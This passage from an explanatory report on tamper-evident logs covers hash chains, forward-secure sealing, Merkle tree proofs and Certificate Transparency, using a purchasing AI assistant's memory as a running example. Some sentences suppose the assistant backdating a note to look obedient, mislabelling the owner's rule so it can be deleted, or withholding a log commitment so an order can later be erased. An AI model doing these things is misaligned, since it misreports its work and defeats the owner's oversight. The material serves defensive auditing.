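| d3 | 9, or 10 if altered | 89 | 90 |
| d4 | 5 | 28 | 35 |
| d5 | 6 | 02 | 51 |
| d6 | 5 | 19 | 62 |

If the firm's accountant wrote down 19 after d6 and the chain now ends in 62, she knows that somebody changed the log. Deleting d3 would have produced 12, and swapping d3 with d6 would have produced 51. She can't tell from the final value which entry changed. If she had also noted 40 after d2 and 28 after d4, she could narrow the change down to d3 or d4.

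The toy rule would not protect a real log, because replacing d3 with any other nine-word sentence also leads to 19. SHA-256 has no known weakness of this kind.

Log files usually store each hash next to its entry. If a forger edits only the text of d3, a checking program finds the mismatch at once. But the forger can also recalculate h3 to h6 in a fraction of a second, and the altered file then passes every internal check. The documentation of waxseal, a Python library that keeps hash-chained logs of AI agents' actions, warns that anyone with write access can recompute a chain that uses no secret key.

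The accountant therefore needs a copy of a hash that the forger can't alter, and it must date from d3 or later. A copy of h2 would not help her, because h2 is the same in both chains. The waxseal documentation suggests sending the latest hash to a time-stamping service or a remote code repository. A small firm could email it to the accountant at the end of each day.

### Time-stamps and newspapers

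Hash chains of this kind go back to *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991), which addresses how to prove that a digital document existed by a certain date. The paper contrasts digital files, which can be changed without visible signs, with an inventor's laboratory notebook. The notebook's pages are numbered and sewn in, and the inventor leaves none blank, so it is hard to add an entry later without leaving signs.

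The simplest time-stamping service keeps a dated copy of every document, but it can then read the documents and needs a lot of storage. Haber and Stornetta had clients send only a hash of the document, which the service signed together with the date and time. This protected privacy and freed the service from keeping records, but a dishonest service could still sign a false date for a favoured client.

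To prevent this, the service links each certificate to the one before it. Certificate 51 contains the time, client number and document hash from certificate 50, plus a hash of certificate 50's link to certificate 49. The service also tells client 50 who made request 51. If somebody later disputes certificate 50, they can ask client 51 for certificate 51 and check that it contains the right hash. They can continue along the chain in either direction as far as they like.

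To backdate a document to a point between certificates 50 and 51, a service would have to change certificate 51, which another client already holds. It can't postdate a document either, because a certificate dated next week must contain hashes the service has not yet received. The only fraud Haber and Stornetta thought possible was a fake chain long enough to exhaust the most suspicious challenger.

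The scheme works only if some clients keep their certificates. Haber and Stornetta therefore proposed a second version that links each request to several later ones, so a challenger needs to find only one of the clients who made them. In a later abstract, *Cryptographically Secure Digital Time-Stamping to Support Trust Management*, they again acknowledged that security depends on "the reliable availability of certain hash values".

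Crosby and Wallach suggest that a time-stamping service publish its latest hash commitment in a newspaper, where almost everyone can see it. Once the paper is in homes and libraries, the service can't replace every copy. Haber and Stornetta's work also led to an online service. A message that May (1994) quoted on a mailing list described plans to combine incoming hashes more than once a minute and make the results widely available. Its author knew of no court that had tested the service. Surety, where Stornetta worked, began selling linked time-stamps in January 1995.

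Haber and Stornetta also described a scheme that needs no central service. A public procedure uses the document's hash to determine which other clients must sign it with the current time, so the document's author can't choose clients who would lie about the time. If half of all clients were willing to cheat and each time-stamp needed 60 signatures, a forger would have to try about a billion billion hashes to find one that selected only cheaters.

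A time-stamp shows that a text existed by a certain moment, but the text may be much older. If the accountant receives a hash on Friday, she knows that d3 was in the log by then, but she can't tell whether the assistant wrote it before Wednesday's order or added it afterwards to look obedient. Haber and Stornetta's remedy was to make time-stamping part of the event. In their example, a telephone exchange can't process the next call without linking information from the previous one. The purchasing assistant could similarly include h5 in its order to Supplier B, which would prove that d0 to d5 existed when the assistant sent the order.

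### A key that the computer destroys

If the firm emails a hash on Monday and an intruder takes over its computer on Thursday, the intruder can change the notes written since Monday without detection. The cryptographers Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee addressed this gap in 1997 with a property called forward integrity. Crosby and Wallach explain that it assumes the log's keeper is honest until a break-in. After that, any change the keeper makes to earlier entries must be detectable, but later entries are not protected.

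Schneier and Kelsey's 1998 paper, *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, describes the best-known design of this kind. The design combines a hash chain with a secret key that changes after every entry. The program uses the key to compute a message authentication code, or seal, which is a short value that only someone with the same key can produce or check. The method would work as follows for the purchasing notes.

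1. The firm's computer and the accountant agree on a secret key, A0, and she keeps a copy elsewhere.
2. When the assistant adds d0, the program computes h0 and seals it with A0.
3. The program hashes A0 to get a new key, A1, and permanently erases A0.
4. When the assistant adds d1, the program seals h1 with A1, replaces A1 with its hash, A2, and continues in the same way.

In symbols:

seal(i) = MAC(A(i), h(i))

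A(i+1) = H(A(i))

An intruder who arrives after d6 finds only the key A7. Rewriting d3 changes h3 to h6, so the intruder needs new seals made with A3 to A6. But the intruder can't recover those keys from A7, because reversing a hash function isn't feasible. The accountant can compute every key from A0 and check every seal. She could also forge every seal, so the firm has to trust her or give A0 to someone else.

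The method works only if the program erases the old keys. Schneier and Kelsey note that an intruder who breaks in after the program seals an entry but before it replaces the key can still alter that entry. The waxseal library uses the same method, but according to its documentation, Python can't reliably wipe a value from memory, so traces of an old key may remain.

Schneier and Kelsey also encrypted each entry with a key derived from its sealing key. In the journal version, *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (1999), they explain that they wanted to stop an intruder from reading old entries as well as changing them. This suits a log that only investigators read. An AI assistant has to reread its notes before it acts, so it would need either the seals without this form of encryption or a second, readable copy.

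No seal can protect entries written after the break-in. An intruder who controls the computer could make it add d7, "The owner has approved all orders from Supplier B," and the program would seal it correctly. Schneier and Kelsey call this the main limitation of their work. They add that an intruder could log a fake attack hours after the real one, so that investigators would trust the entries the intruder wrote in between.

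This limitation matters more for an assistant's memory than for an ordinary server log. One can reasonably assume that a server kept accurate records until somebody broke in. If the assistant itself is unreliable, there may have been no such period, and the seals will protect its false notes as well as its true ones.

Schneier and Kelsey also say that their method is useful only when the logging machine lacks a reliable, secure connection to a trusted one. With such a connection, the machine could send each entry to the trusted machine immediately. They had in mind devices such as electronic wallets, which contact a bank only now and then. A purchasing assistant needs a connection to place orders, so the firm could send every note, or at least its hash, to the accountant right away. Sealing would still help during an outage.

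Two machines that don't trust each other can also exchange their latest chain values, with each entering the other's value in its own log. Schneier and Kelsey call this extension a hash lattice. The purchasing assistant and the firm's bookkeeping program could do this every evening. Someone who wanted to rewrite d3 would then have to alter the bookkeeping log as well, which is much harder if different people run the two systems than if the same administrator runs both.

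### Cutting off the end

An intruder can also shorten the log. If he deletes d5 and d6, the toy chain ends in 28, which was the correct value after d4. The remaining hashes match and the seals on d0 to d4 are genuine, but the record of the order to Supplier B is gone. The accountant will notice if she holds the later value, 19, or knows there were seven entries. If her latest value is 28, the shortened log looks complete.

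Schneier and Kelsey's answer is to end each finished log with a closing record. The program seals this final entry and destroys the key. An intruder who arrives later can't write a valid closing record after d4, because that would require A5. An assistant's memory has no natural end, but the firm could close one log each night and start another in the morning. The accountant would need to know that each new log had begun, or an intruder could delete a whole day's log unnoticed.

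The changing key gives some protection while a log is still open. After d6, the computer holds A7. If an intruder deletes d5 and d6 and then lets the assistant continue, the next note will be sixth in the file and will need a seal made with A5, a key that no longer exists. According to its documentation, waxseal detects a shortened log because its key can't return to an earlier position.

### When a change of format looks like tampering

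A hash depends on the exact data that a program feeds into it, so a harmless software update can make unaltered entries fail the check. Suppose the firm opens its second office and a programmer adds an "office" field to the log. When the new checking program recomputes the old hashes, it includes this field and leaves it empty for d0 to d6. The extra field changes the data being hashed, so all seven notes fail even though nobody has touched them.

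The developer of waxseal reports that this happened to a production system, where every historical record failed verification after an update added fields to the hashed data. The developer also describes a failure in August 2026 at beads, a memory tool for AI agents. A release accidentally changed the database format, and when users went back to the previous version, that version would not open the database. The only workaround was to turn off the safety check entirely. Both accounts come from someone promoting an alternative, but the mechanism is easy to reproduce.

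Staff who have seen seven untouched notes reported as forgeries may ignore the next warning, which could be about d3.

In waxseal, the chain covers a short header with a fixed layout, and the header contains a hash of the entry's content. A programmer can therefore add an office field to new notes without changing how the program checks old ones. Each entry also carries a fingerprint of its header's layout. If the checking program doesn't recognize the fingerprint, it reports the entry as "unverifiable" rather than tampered with. This distinction is sensible as long as someone investigates the unverifiable entries. Otherwise, a forger has a reason to make an altered note look like one in an unknown format.

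### A deployed scheme that fell short

Many Linux computers keep their logs in journald, part of the systemd software that starts and manages the system. It can seal logs with a key that changes with time rather than with each entry. Its lead developer, Poettering, explained in *Tempering the Logging Data when Knowing the Verification Key / Time Synchronization* that the program derives a new key from the old one and securely deletes the old one. If the computer's clock jumps forward, the program can move through several keys at once. If the clock jumps back, the program no longer has the key it needs for the earlier time.

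*Forward Secure Sealing*, from the documentation for Ghaf, a system that uses this feature, claims that any modification to a sealed entry is detectable, even if the attacker has full control of the machine.

Dörre and Ottenhues (2023), in *Secure Logging in between Theory and Practice*, examined the program and found that it did not keep this promise. They traced several weaknesses to a gap between the cryptographic model and the way the larger program used it. Three public vulnerability records describe the results for version 253 of systemd:

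- An attacker could change past entries in a sealed log without causing an error in the integrity check, according to OSV's *CVE-2023-31439* (2023).
- An attacker could cut off part of a sealed log and resume sealing, again without an error, according to Debian's *CVE-2023-31438*.
- An attacker could alter a sealed log so that some views left out existing messages, according to NVD's *CVE-2023-31437 Detail*.

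The last weakness resembles the altered index that hid d3 from a search while the note itself stayed on the disc.

According to all three records, the vendor reportedly denied that any of the findings was a security vulnerability. That is hard to accept for the first two, since sealing exists to expose such changes. The project later merged patches from Dörre and Ottenhues, and their scheme is now the basis of journald's sealing. Debian, a Linux distribution, still lists the versions in two of its older releases as vulnerable.

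A firm that relies on a sealed memory should therefore test the checking program as well as the choice of hash function. It could make two copies of the log, change d3 in one, delete d5 and d6 from the other, and confirm that the program reports both changes.

### The cost of checking

Adding an entry to a hash chain takes little computation, because the program needs only the previous hash and the new text. Checking takes more work. If the accountant holds h2 and the keeper gives her h6, she has to obtain d3, d4, d5 and d6 and recompute each hash. She can't skip d4, even if she cares only about d3, because she needs it to compute h4, and she needs h4 to compute h5 and then h6.

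The keeper can let an auditor check the chain without showing her private notes. Schneier and Kelsey built their chain from encrypted entries, so a verifier can check it but can't read them. With waxseal, the headers would be enough to check the links. But in both cases, the auditor still needs some data for every entry in between.

Crosby and Wallach conclude that hash chains are practical only for small volumes, or where every auditor already receives every entry. One firm's assistant could easily produce a small enough volume. At 100 notes a day, it would write 36,500 a year, and an ordinary computer could recompute that chain in well under a second.

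The work of checking a chain grows quickly when many customers share one log. If an AI company kept the memories of a million customers in a single chain, a firm that wanted to check its own seven notes would have to process everyone else's entries, or at least a hash for each. Every additional auditor would have to repeat the work. An auditor can't check only a random sample either, because the calculation fails if any entry is missing. Crosby and Wallach avoid this by arranging the hashes in a tree, which lets an auditor skip the entries that don't concern her.

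## How can a log prove that nothing was removed without showing everything?

To check a hash chain, the firm's accountant needs data for every entry since her last check. With a Merkle tree, she needs only a few hashes. To build the tree, a program hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one value, the root, is left. The root depends on every entry. The keeper signs the root and the number of entries together and publishes them as the log's commitment.

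### Building the tree

Laurie, Langley and Kasper (2013), in *Certificate Transparency*, give an exact definition. They wrote it for public logs of the certificates that browsers use to check a website's identity, but it works for any list of entries. It has two main rules:

root of one entry = H(0x00 || entry)

root of n entries = H(0x01 || root of the first s entries || root of the rest)

H is SHA-256, and s is the largest power of two smaller than n. The prefixes 0x00 and 0x01 are single bytes. For the seven purchasing notes, s is 4, so d0 to d3 go on the left and d4 to d6 on the right. The program then splits the three notes on the right into a pair, d4 and d5, and a single note, d6.

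The tree below uses Laurie and colleagues' letters. Each combined hash comes from the two values indented one step below it, where the upper value is the left one. The letter d without a number is the hash of entry d3.

```
root (all seven notes)
    k (covers d0 to d3)
        g (covers d0 and d1)
            a = hash of d0
            b = hash of d1
        h (covers d2 and d3)
            c = hash of d2
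            d = hash of d3
    l (covers d4 to d6)
        i (covers d4 and d5)
            e = hash of d4
            f = hash of d5
        j = hash of d6
```

The number of entries determines the shape of the tree, so anyone who builds it from the same seven notes gets the same root.

The prefixes prevent someone from passing off part of the tree as an entry. Without them, the root would be H(k || l), the same as the root of a log whose only entry is k followed by l. The program puts a 0 in front of an entry and a 1 in front of a pair before hashing them, so the two inputs always differ.

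*Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, 2021) replaced the 2013 document but kept this tree. It allowed other hash functions and added step-by-step instructions for checking proofs.

### Proving that one note is in the log

We again use a toy rule, which leaves out the prefixes, to make the calculation easy to follow. An entry's value is its number of words. To get a pair's value, we multiply the left value by 7, add the right value, and keep the last two digits.

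| Node | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| a, b, c, d | Words in d0, d1, d2, d3 | 6, 6, 4, 9 |
| e, f, j | Words in d4, d5, d6 | 5, 6, 5 |
| g | 7 × 6 + 6 | 48 |
| h | 7 × 4 + 9 | 37 |
| i | 7 × 5 + 6 | 41 |
| k | 7 × 48 + 37 = 373 | 73 |
| l | 7 × 41 + 5 = 292 | 92 |
| root | 7 × 73 + 92 = 603 | 03 |

Suppose the accountant holds the signed root, 03, and the keeper sends her the text of d3. The inclusion proof for d3 is [c, g, l], whose values are 4, 48 and 92. She checks it as follows.

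1. She counts nine words in d3, so d is 9.
2. She combines c and d to get h: 7 × 4 + 9 = 37.
3. She combines g and h to get k: 7 × 48 + 37 = 373, or 73.
4. She combines k and l to get the root: 7 × 73 + 92 = 603, or 03.

The result matches the signed root, so d3 is in the log. If the keeper had sent her the version with "any large order", d would be 10 and she would get a root of 10.

The accountant also has to know which value goes on the left in each step. She can work this out from the entry's number. In binary, 3 is 011. Reading from the right, each 1 puts the hash from the proof on the left and each 0 puts it on the right, so c and g go on the left and l on the right. (Entry d6 has no partner at the lowest level and skips it, so its proof is just [i, k].)

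The proof therefore also establishes d3's position in the log. With a second proof for d6, the accountant would know that the rule about Supplier B entered the log before the record of the order, without reading the other five notes.

She might still be able to guess d2, because it is short and the proof for d3 includes its hash, c. She could hash "Preferred supplier: Supplier A." and the same sentence with other suppliers' names until a hash matched c. The firm can prevent this by adding a long random value to each note before hashing it. Crosby and Wallach leave secrecy out of their design and suggest encrypting the entries.

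### Proving that the log has only grown

An inclusion proof connects a note to only one root, so to check whether anyone has rewritten the log since March, the accountant has to connect the March root to the current one.

Suppose she received a commitment when the log contained only d0, d1 and d2. The root of that smaller tree combines g with c, which gives 7 × 48 + 4 = 340, whose last two digits are 40. The log now has seven entries and the root 03. The keeper sends her the consistency proof [c, d, g, l], whose values are 4, 9, 48 and 92, and she uses it to calculate both roots.

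| Root | Steps | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Old, three entries | g with c: 7 × 48 + 4 = 340 | 40 |
| New, seven entries | c with d gives h = 37; g with h gives k = 73; k with l gives 603 | 03 |

Both results match the roots she holds. The hashes c and g cover the three old notes, and both calculations use them. Only the calculation of the new root uses d and l, which cover the four notes added since. She has confirmed that the first three notes are unchanged without seeing any of the seven.

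Suppose an employee changes "above 2,000 euros" in d1 to "far above 2,000 euros". This changes b to 7 and g to 49, and the new root becomes 52. The keeper signs 52 and has to send the accountant a value for g. If it sends 49, she gets the right new root, but her old root comes out as 47 instead of 40. If it sends the original 48, the old root is right, but the new one comes out as 03 instead of 52. The check fails either way because the same g has to fit both roots.

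If the employee deletes d1, every later note moves up one place. The first pair becomes d0 and d2, so g is 7 × 6 + 4 = 46, and the third entry is d3, with a value of 9. The old root comes out as 7 × 46 + 9 = 331, or 31, and the check fails again.

A keeper that cut d5 and d6 off the end could wait until the assistant added enough new notes to bring the total above seven, but it would have no valid proof connecting the accountant's seven-entry root to the new root.

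Some consistency proofs are shorter. The root of the four-entry log is k, so the proof from four entries to seven is [l]. A consistency proof for a log of n entries contains at most ceil(log2 n) + 1 hashes, where "ceil" means rounding up. The proof from three entries to seven contains 4 hashes, the maximum for a log of seven entries.

An inclusion proof for a log with n entries needs at most ceil(log2 n) hashes. For a memory with 100,000 entries, that is at most 17 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 544 bytes. Doubling the size of the log adds one hash. If an AI company kept seven notes for each of a million customers in a single tree, the proof for one note would need at most 23 hashes, or 736 bytes.

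Software from different companies also needs a common format for these proofs. The IETF, which publishes internet standards, issued one in April 2026. *COSE Receipts* (Steele, 2026) defines receipts of inclusion and consistency for the 2021 version of the tree. If the vendor of the purchasing assistant used this format, the accountant could check the vendor's proofs with a program written by someone else.

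### What an auditor can conclude

Merkle trees had long protected data that doesn't change. Crosby and Wallach added a way to compare different versions of a growing log. Their "history tree" is almost the same as the tree above, except that it puts placeholders in the empty positions.

They call the property they want "historical consistency". Suppose the accountant has a valid consistency proof connecting the March commitment to the June one, and a valid inclusion proof for entry number 3 under each commitment. Historical consistency means that both inclusion proofs must be for the same text, so the keeper can't prove one wording of d3 to her in March and another in June.

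Dowling, Günther and colleagues, in *Secure Logging Schemes and Certificate Transparency*, proved a closely related result for the tree that Laurie and colleagues defined. If the keeper can produce a valid consistency proof when the old log is not the beginning of the new one, somebody can use the keeper's output to find a collision, which is two different inputs with the same hash.

In the example, the old root is the hash of g followed by c. If the keeper sends a different g that still produces the old root, it has found a collision. If it sends the original g, then g must also be part of the new tree, so the keeper can change d1 only by finding a different entry that still leads to g, which again requires a collision. Nobody knows a feasible way to find one for SHA-256. Dowling and colleagues add that Crosby's earlier proofs assumed that every root came from a real list of entries, which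 an auditor can't assume when a dishonest keeper supplies the roots.

They also considered a dishonest auditor. In their model, the keeper accepts an entry by signing a promise to add it within a set time. An auditor can't frame an honest keeper for breaking such a promise without forging a signature or finding a collision. This would matter to an AI company if a customer accused it of dropping d3.

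Crosby and Wallach's guarantee doesn't require any trust in the keeper, but it does require unbroken hashes and signatures, at least one honest auditor, and clients that pass on each new commitment right away. Promptness matters because a client might later try to remove an entry it had added. If the assistant withheld the commitment for d6, its vendor could later help it remove the order from the log, and nobody else would hold a root that included the order. The firm's software should therefore send each commitment to the accountant before the assistant does anything else.

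An auditor doesn't have to check every commitment, but each one must have some chance of being checked. If the auditor picks 10% of commitments at random, a keeper that falsifies 50 of them has about a 0.5% chance of going undetected, but a keeper that falsifies only one has a 90% chance. In an assistant's memory, one may be enough to cause harm, because a single session without d3 could lead to the order from Supplier B. Since the proofs are so small, the firm might as well check every commitment.

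Somebody must run these checks, because a log that nobody audits is not tamper-evident, however well its tree is built. In *Think Global, Act Local*, Meiklejohn, Kalinnikov and colleagues (2020) argue that users cannot verify that outside auditors are doing their job. A user who distrusts the auditors would normally have to audit the whole log. The paper, mostly by researchers at Google, proposes a registry called Mog in which each user audits only the history of their own entries. This would suit a firm whose notes share a log with those of many other customers.

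Even with honest auditors, a keeper could show the assistant and the accountant different logs, each with valid proofs. This is called a split view, and detecting it requires someone to compare the two logs' commitments.

### Speed and storage

Crosby and Wallach tested a prototype on four million log messages, collected over 106 hours from thirteen servers in their department. They replayed the messages 20 times to get a log of 80 million. The proof for a randomly chosen message was about 3 KB. A hash chain would have required 40 million hashes on average, or about 800 MB. The prototype's proofs would have been smaller without the 20 bytes of data attached to each hash to support searches.

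The prototype added 1,750 messages a second on one processor core, while the servers had produced about ten a second. Signing the commitments took 83% of the time, and Crosby and Wallach estimated that the prototype could add 10,500 messages a second if another machine did the signing. The keeper can also sign once for a batch of messages, because a later root covers all the earlier entries. Crosby and Wallach estimated that one signature for every 16 messages would allow about 17,000 a second.

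The prototype produced 8,600 proofs a second for messages among the latest five million, which were still in the computer's working memory. For messages from anywhere in the log, it produced only 32 a second because it had to fetch data from the disk. The tree also nearly doubled the storage, adding 13.6 GB to the 14.0 GB of messages.

The prototype used SHA-1, a hash function for which researchers have since found collisions, so a firm should not copy that choice. Current software uses stronger hashes and is fast enough for most purposes. transparency.dev's *Tessera v1.0 is here* reports that the Tessera log-building library can add more than 10,000 entries a second on an ordinary file system. transparency.dev's *Introducing TesseraCT* reports that existing certificate logs receive roughly 300 entries a second. A purchasing assistant that writes 100 notes a day would add entries far more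 slowly than either rate.

A history tree also works well with write-once storage, because once a part of the tree is full, its hash never changes. When the assistant adds d3, for instance, the program can calculate the final values of h and k and write them to the disc right after the note. The accountant could then use her March commitment to check whether the firm had swapped the disc for a forged copy, which she could not detect from the disc alone.

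### Finding every note of one kind

The accountant can ask for a proof of d3 only if she knows d3 exists. If she asks for all notes about Supplier B, a dishonest keeper could send d6 and leave out d3, as the altered index did on the write-once disc.

Crosby and Wallach solve this by attaching labels to the tree, a method they call Merkle aggregation. The program labels each note "yes" or "no" depending on whether it mentions Supplier B. A node higher up gets "yes" if either node below it has "yes". The program includes the labels when it calculates the hashes, so nobody can change a label without changing the root.

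In the example, only d3 and d6 are labelled "yes". The keeper answers the accountant's request with these two notes and three hashes labelled "no": c, g and i. These five pieces cover the whole log, so she can calculate the root from them. To hide d3, the keeper would have to present its hash, or one above it, with the label "no", and she would then calculate the wrong root.

The labels can also be numbers. If each node recorded the largest order value below it, the accountant could request all orders above 2,000 euros and know that the list was complete. She could use the list to check whether the assistant had followed d1, provided that the assistant had recorded the true amounts.

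Crosby and Wallach suggest a Bloom filter for searches with an unlimited number of keywords. The filter is a compact summary of which words occur below a node. It never rules out a word that occurs there, but it sometimes matches one that doesn't, so the keeper may send a few irrelevant notes.

The firm must choose its labels when it starts the log, and an auditor must be able to recalculate them from the notes. Recalculating is easy for a label like "contains the words Supplier B" but harder for "is an instruction from the owner", because somebody has to judge what counts as an instruction. If the owner had written "Check with me before using the Hamburg people again", the keyword label would miss the note even if Supplier B is the firm in Hamburg.

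### Deleting notes and proving which ones

The same labels let a keeper delete agreed kinds of entry and prove that it deleted nothing else. Suppose the firm wants to keep the owner's instructions and all orders, but lets the keeper delete the assistant's observations. Every note except d5 then gets the label "keep".

The keeper can erase the text of d5 as long as it retains the hash f and its label. The root stays the same, and so do the proofs for the other six notes. If the accountant asks for d5, the keeper sends her f and the label that permits the deletion, along with the hashes e, j and k, which connect f to the root. The keeper could not answer this way if it had erased d3, because the hash of d3 carries the label "keep".

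Crosby and Wallach tried this on their log of four million messages by deleting everything except the messages from one server. The prototype took 14 seconds to prepare the reduced tree. It removed 98.08% of the messages but only 95.1% of the tree's nodes, because it had to keep a hash and labels for each deleted part.

This method can remove a private telephone number from a tamper-evident memory, which a tombstone can't do. The keeper must erase the note's random value along with its text, because otherwise anyone could recover the telephone number by hashing every possible number. On write-once storage, the method saves no space, and the text stays on the disc unless somebody destroys it.

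Deletion can also make old commitments useless. Suppose the keeper is allowed to delete d4 and d5 and keeps only i, the hash that covers both. A commitment issued just after d4 was added depends on e, which the keeper no longer has, so the keeper can't connect that commitment to a later one. Crosby and Wallach therefore say that auditors must finish any checks that use such commitments before the deletion.

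The method also depends on correct labels. Crosby and Wallach assume that clients label their entries properly, but here the client is the assistant. If the assistant labelled d3, the owner's rule, as one of its own observations, the keeper could delete the rule and still prove that the deletion followed the firm's policy.

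## What does Certificate Transparency add, and how has it performed?

A Merkle tree protects a note once it is in the log, but the writer may never submit it. Certificate Transparency, the system for which Laurie and colleagues defined their tree, gives the writer a strong reason to submit it. Its public logs hold the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. Chrome and other browsers refuse to open a site unless its certificate comes with evidence of submission to a log. Google opened the first of these logs in 2013, so there is a long record of how they fail.

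### Certificates and the DigiNotar break-in

When a browser connects to a bank's website, the site sends a certificate, a short file that ties the site's name to a public key. A certificate authority, usually a company, signs the certificate after checking that the applicant controls the name. Browsers and operating systems come with lists of trusted authorities. Each authority can vouch for almost any site, so one careless or compromised authority puts almost every site at risk. In 2011, attackers broke into the Dutch authority DigiNotar and used its keys to issue hundreds of certificates. *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025), a report by the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, calls the break-in a wake-up call that motivated Certificate Transparency. Before Certificate Transparency, website owners had no public list where they could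 check for certificates that somebody else had obtained in their name.

### How a certificate reaches the browser

In Certificate Transparency, the writer is the authority, and the keeper is the organization that runs the log. The process has seven steps.

1. The authority prepares a "precertificate" with the details of the certificate it intends to issue, and sends it to several logs.
2. Each log returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to add the certificate within a fixed time, usually 24 hours.
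3. The authority puts the timestamps into the final certificate and gives it to the website's owner.
4. A visitor's browser checks the timestamps and refuses to open the site if too few come from logs it recognizes.
5. The log adds the entry to its Merkle tree and signs a new commitment.
6. Auditors request inclusion proofs for promised certificates and consistency proofs between commitments.
7. Domain owners, or services working for them, read the new entries and look for certificates they did not ask for.

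In step 2, the log's operator promises to add the certificate later so that the authority can finish it without waiting for the tree to be updated. A fraudulent certificate could therefore be in use for up to a day before anyone can find it in the log. If the certificate is still missing after that, the signed timestamp is evidence that the operator broke the promise.

Laurie and colleagues also hold an authority as responsible for a faulty precertificate as for a faulty certificate, so it can't escape blame by saying that it never issued the final version. They require each log to store the whole chain of signatures that leads from a certificate to a trusted authority, which shows who is at fault. Logs reject certificates without such a chain, because otherwise anyone could flood them with worthless entries. A log's operator must also let everyone read and share the log's contents without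 conditions.

Google checks the logs that Chrome recognizes. *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs* (Acer, 2025), by a Chrome engineer, describes a program that tests whether the logs are reachable, include the certificates they should, and have consistent trees. Google expects each log to be available 99% of the time and correct all of the time.

### Why the browser's refusal matters

Browsers give authorities a reason to log every certificate by rejecting those that aren't logged, since few customers want a certificate that gives their visitors an error page. Otherwise, an authority would have little reason to log a certificate it should never have issued, because a public log exposes its mistakes. Laurie and colleagues intended this, writing in 2013 that rejecting unlogged certificates would effectively force authorities to log everything. If an attacker with stolen keys keeps his certificate out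 of the logs, browsers reject it, and if he submits it, the website's owner can find it. An assistant's software could similarly ignore any note that lacks a log's timestamp.

Chrome has required timestamps for all newly issued certificates since April 2018. Apple's devices also require them, and Firefox has required them on desktop since February 2025. Chrome and Apple require two timestamps for a certificate valid for up to 180 days and three for a longer one.

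For years, the only penalty for not logging a certificate was that browsers rejected it. Andrew Ayer, who runs a monitoring service called Cert Spotter, explained in *Certificate Authorities Are Once Again Issuing Certificates That Don't Work* (2025) that authorities could still issue unlogged certificates to customers who didn't need them to work in browsers. According to DigiCert, a large authority, some customers wanted to keep their domain names private for branding or network security. Chrome now requires the authorities it trusts to log certificates. On 1 June 2026, DigiCert stopped letting customers opt out of logging.

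Certificate Transparency checks have gaps. According to *Change to Chrome's CT policy* (DeBlasio, 2026), Chrome applies its check only to certificates from authorities on its default list, so certificates from an authority that a company installs on its own computers are exempt. Some apps use an old, frozen list of logs. This list includes two imitation logs whose keys are freely available, according to Google's Certificate Transparency documentation. Anyone can use those keys to sign timestamps and get an unlogged certificate past those apps' checks.

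A timestamp also doesn't show that a certificate is legitimate. Laurie and colleagues point out that the domain's owner may not have checked the logs, or the authority may have refused to revoke the certificate.

### Two readers, two histories

Suppose the vendor that keeps the purchasing notes secretly earns a commission from Supplier B. It could show the accountant the complete log and the assistant a log without d3. The table uses the toy rule for trees, in which a note's value is its word count.

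| Time | The accountant's log | The assistant's log |
|---|---|---|
| Just before the order | d0 to d5: six entries, root 52 | d0, d1, d2, d4, d5: five entries, root 89 |
| Just after the order | d0 to d6: seven entries, root 03 | d0, d1, d2, d4, d5, d6: six entries, root 30 |

Both logs pass every check a single reader can make. The accountant can get an inclusion proof for d3 and a consistency proof from six entries to seven. The assistant can get a consistency proof from five entries to six. The assistant has never seen the rule, so it orders from Supplier B without asking. The accountant then finds the rule in her log, three places before the order, and concludes that the assistant ignored it.

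The two readers can catch the vendor by comparing their commitments. The accountant has a signed root of 52 for six entries, and the assistant has a signed root of 30 for the same number. An honest log has only one root for each size, so the two signed roots together prove that the vendor cheated. If the readers had commitments for different sizes, they could ask the vendor for a consistency proof between the two commitments, which it could not produce.

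The vendor can't reconcile the two histories later. If it adds d3 to the end of the assistant's log, the entries will still be in a different order from the accountant's, so it has to keep the histories separate for as long as both readers use the log.

### Comparing commitments

Laurie and colleagues called this kind of comparison "gossip". They wanted everyone who used a log to exchange commitments, but left the method to a later document. In 2013 they expected that any split view would be discovered promptly and publicly. Laurie and colleagues made a large concession in a March 2021 draft of the second version. The system had begun with "untrusted logs", but they now wrote that users had to treat each log as a trusted third party, because a log that showed different views to different clients could get around the auditing.

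One obstacle is privacy, because a browser that requests an inclusion proof from a log reveals to the log's operator which site the user is visiting. Laurie and colleagues suggested that browsers could ask a trusted auditor instead, or request proofs for a whole batch of certificates from around the same time.

Chrome at first dealt with the problem by requiring one timestamp from a log run by Google. According to Hardenize, a company that monitors website security, Chrome began checking in March 2021 whether certificates timestamped by a log actually appear in it, and dropped the requirement for a Google log from April 2022. These checks help Chrome's users, but they depend on Google.

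People who run monitors also do some of this work by hand. They save the commitments they receive and report contradictions on a public mailing list, where others can check them against their own copies. This works for certificate logs because many people read them. The purchasing notes have only a few readers, and one of them is a program that would compare commitments only if someone built it to.

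### Independent witnesses

A witness is an independent party that signs a log's commitments. It remembers the latest commitment it has signed for each log. When the keeper presents a new one, the witness checks the consistency proof and signs only if the proof is valid. It doesn't need to read the entries.

If the firm used a witness, the assistant's software could reject any commitment the witness hadn't signed. An honest witness that had signed root 52 for six entries would not sign root 30 for the same number of entries. With several witnesses, the vendor might try to show a different history to each. The firm can guard against this by requiring signatures from a majority. If two of three witnesses must sign, any two valid commitments share at least one witness, so the vendor would need that witness's help to cheat.

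As of 2026, witnesses exist but don't yet protect most web browsing. IPng Networks, which runs several certificate logs, offers witnesses as a courtesy to developers. For ordinary certificates, Chrome requires timestamps from logs but not signatures from witnesses.

A new format called Merkle Tree Certificates would make witnesses part of issuing a certificate. According to slides published by transparency.dev, the authority first adds an entry to its own log and signs a commitment. It then gets signatures from witnesses and from mirrors, which hold full copies of the log. The finished certificate contains an inclusion proof and all these signatures. The browser checks them when it connects, so it no longer has to rely on a promise that the log will add the certificate later.

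Google (2026) writes that under this system nobody can issue a certificate without including it in a public tree. Google also wants the format because it keeps connections fast when websites adopt signatures that can withstand quantum computers. It is testing the format on real internet traffic, in the first of three planned phases. *Chrome MTC Testing and Validation Trust Store* explains how authorities and mirrors can add their keys to a test version of Chrome's list.

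### Logs that broke their promises

Ayer's *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures* counts 23 failures between 2016 and 2025 and classes 16 as fatal, meaning that the log could not recover.

| What went wrong | Failures | Fatal |
|---|---|---|
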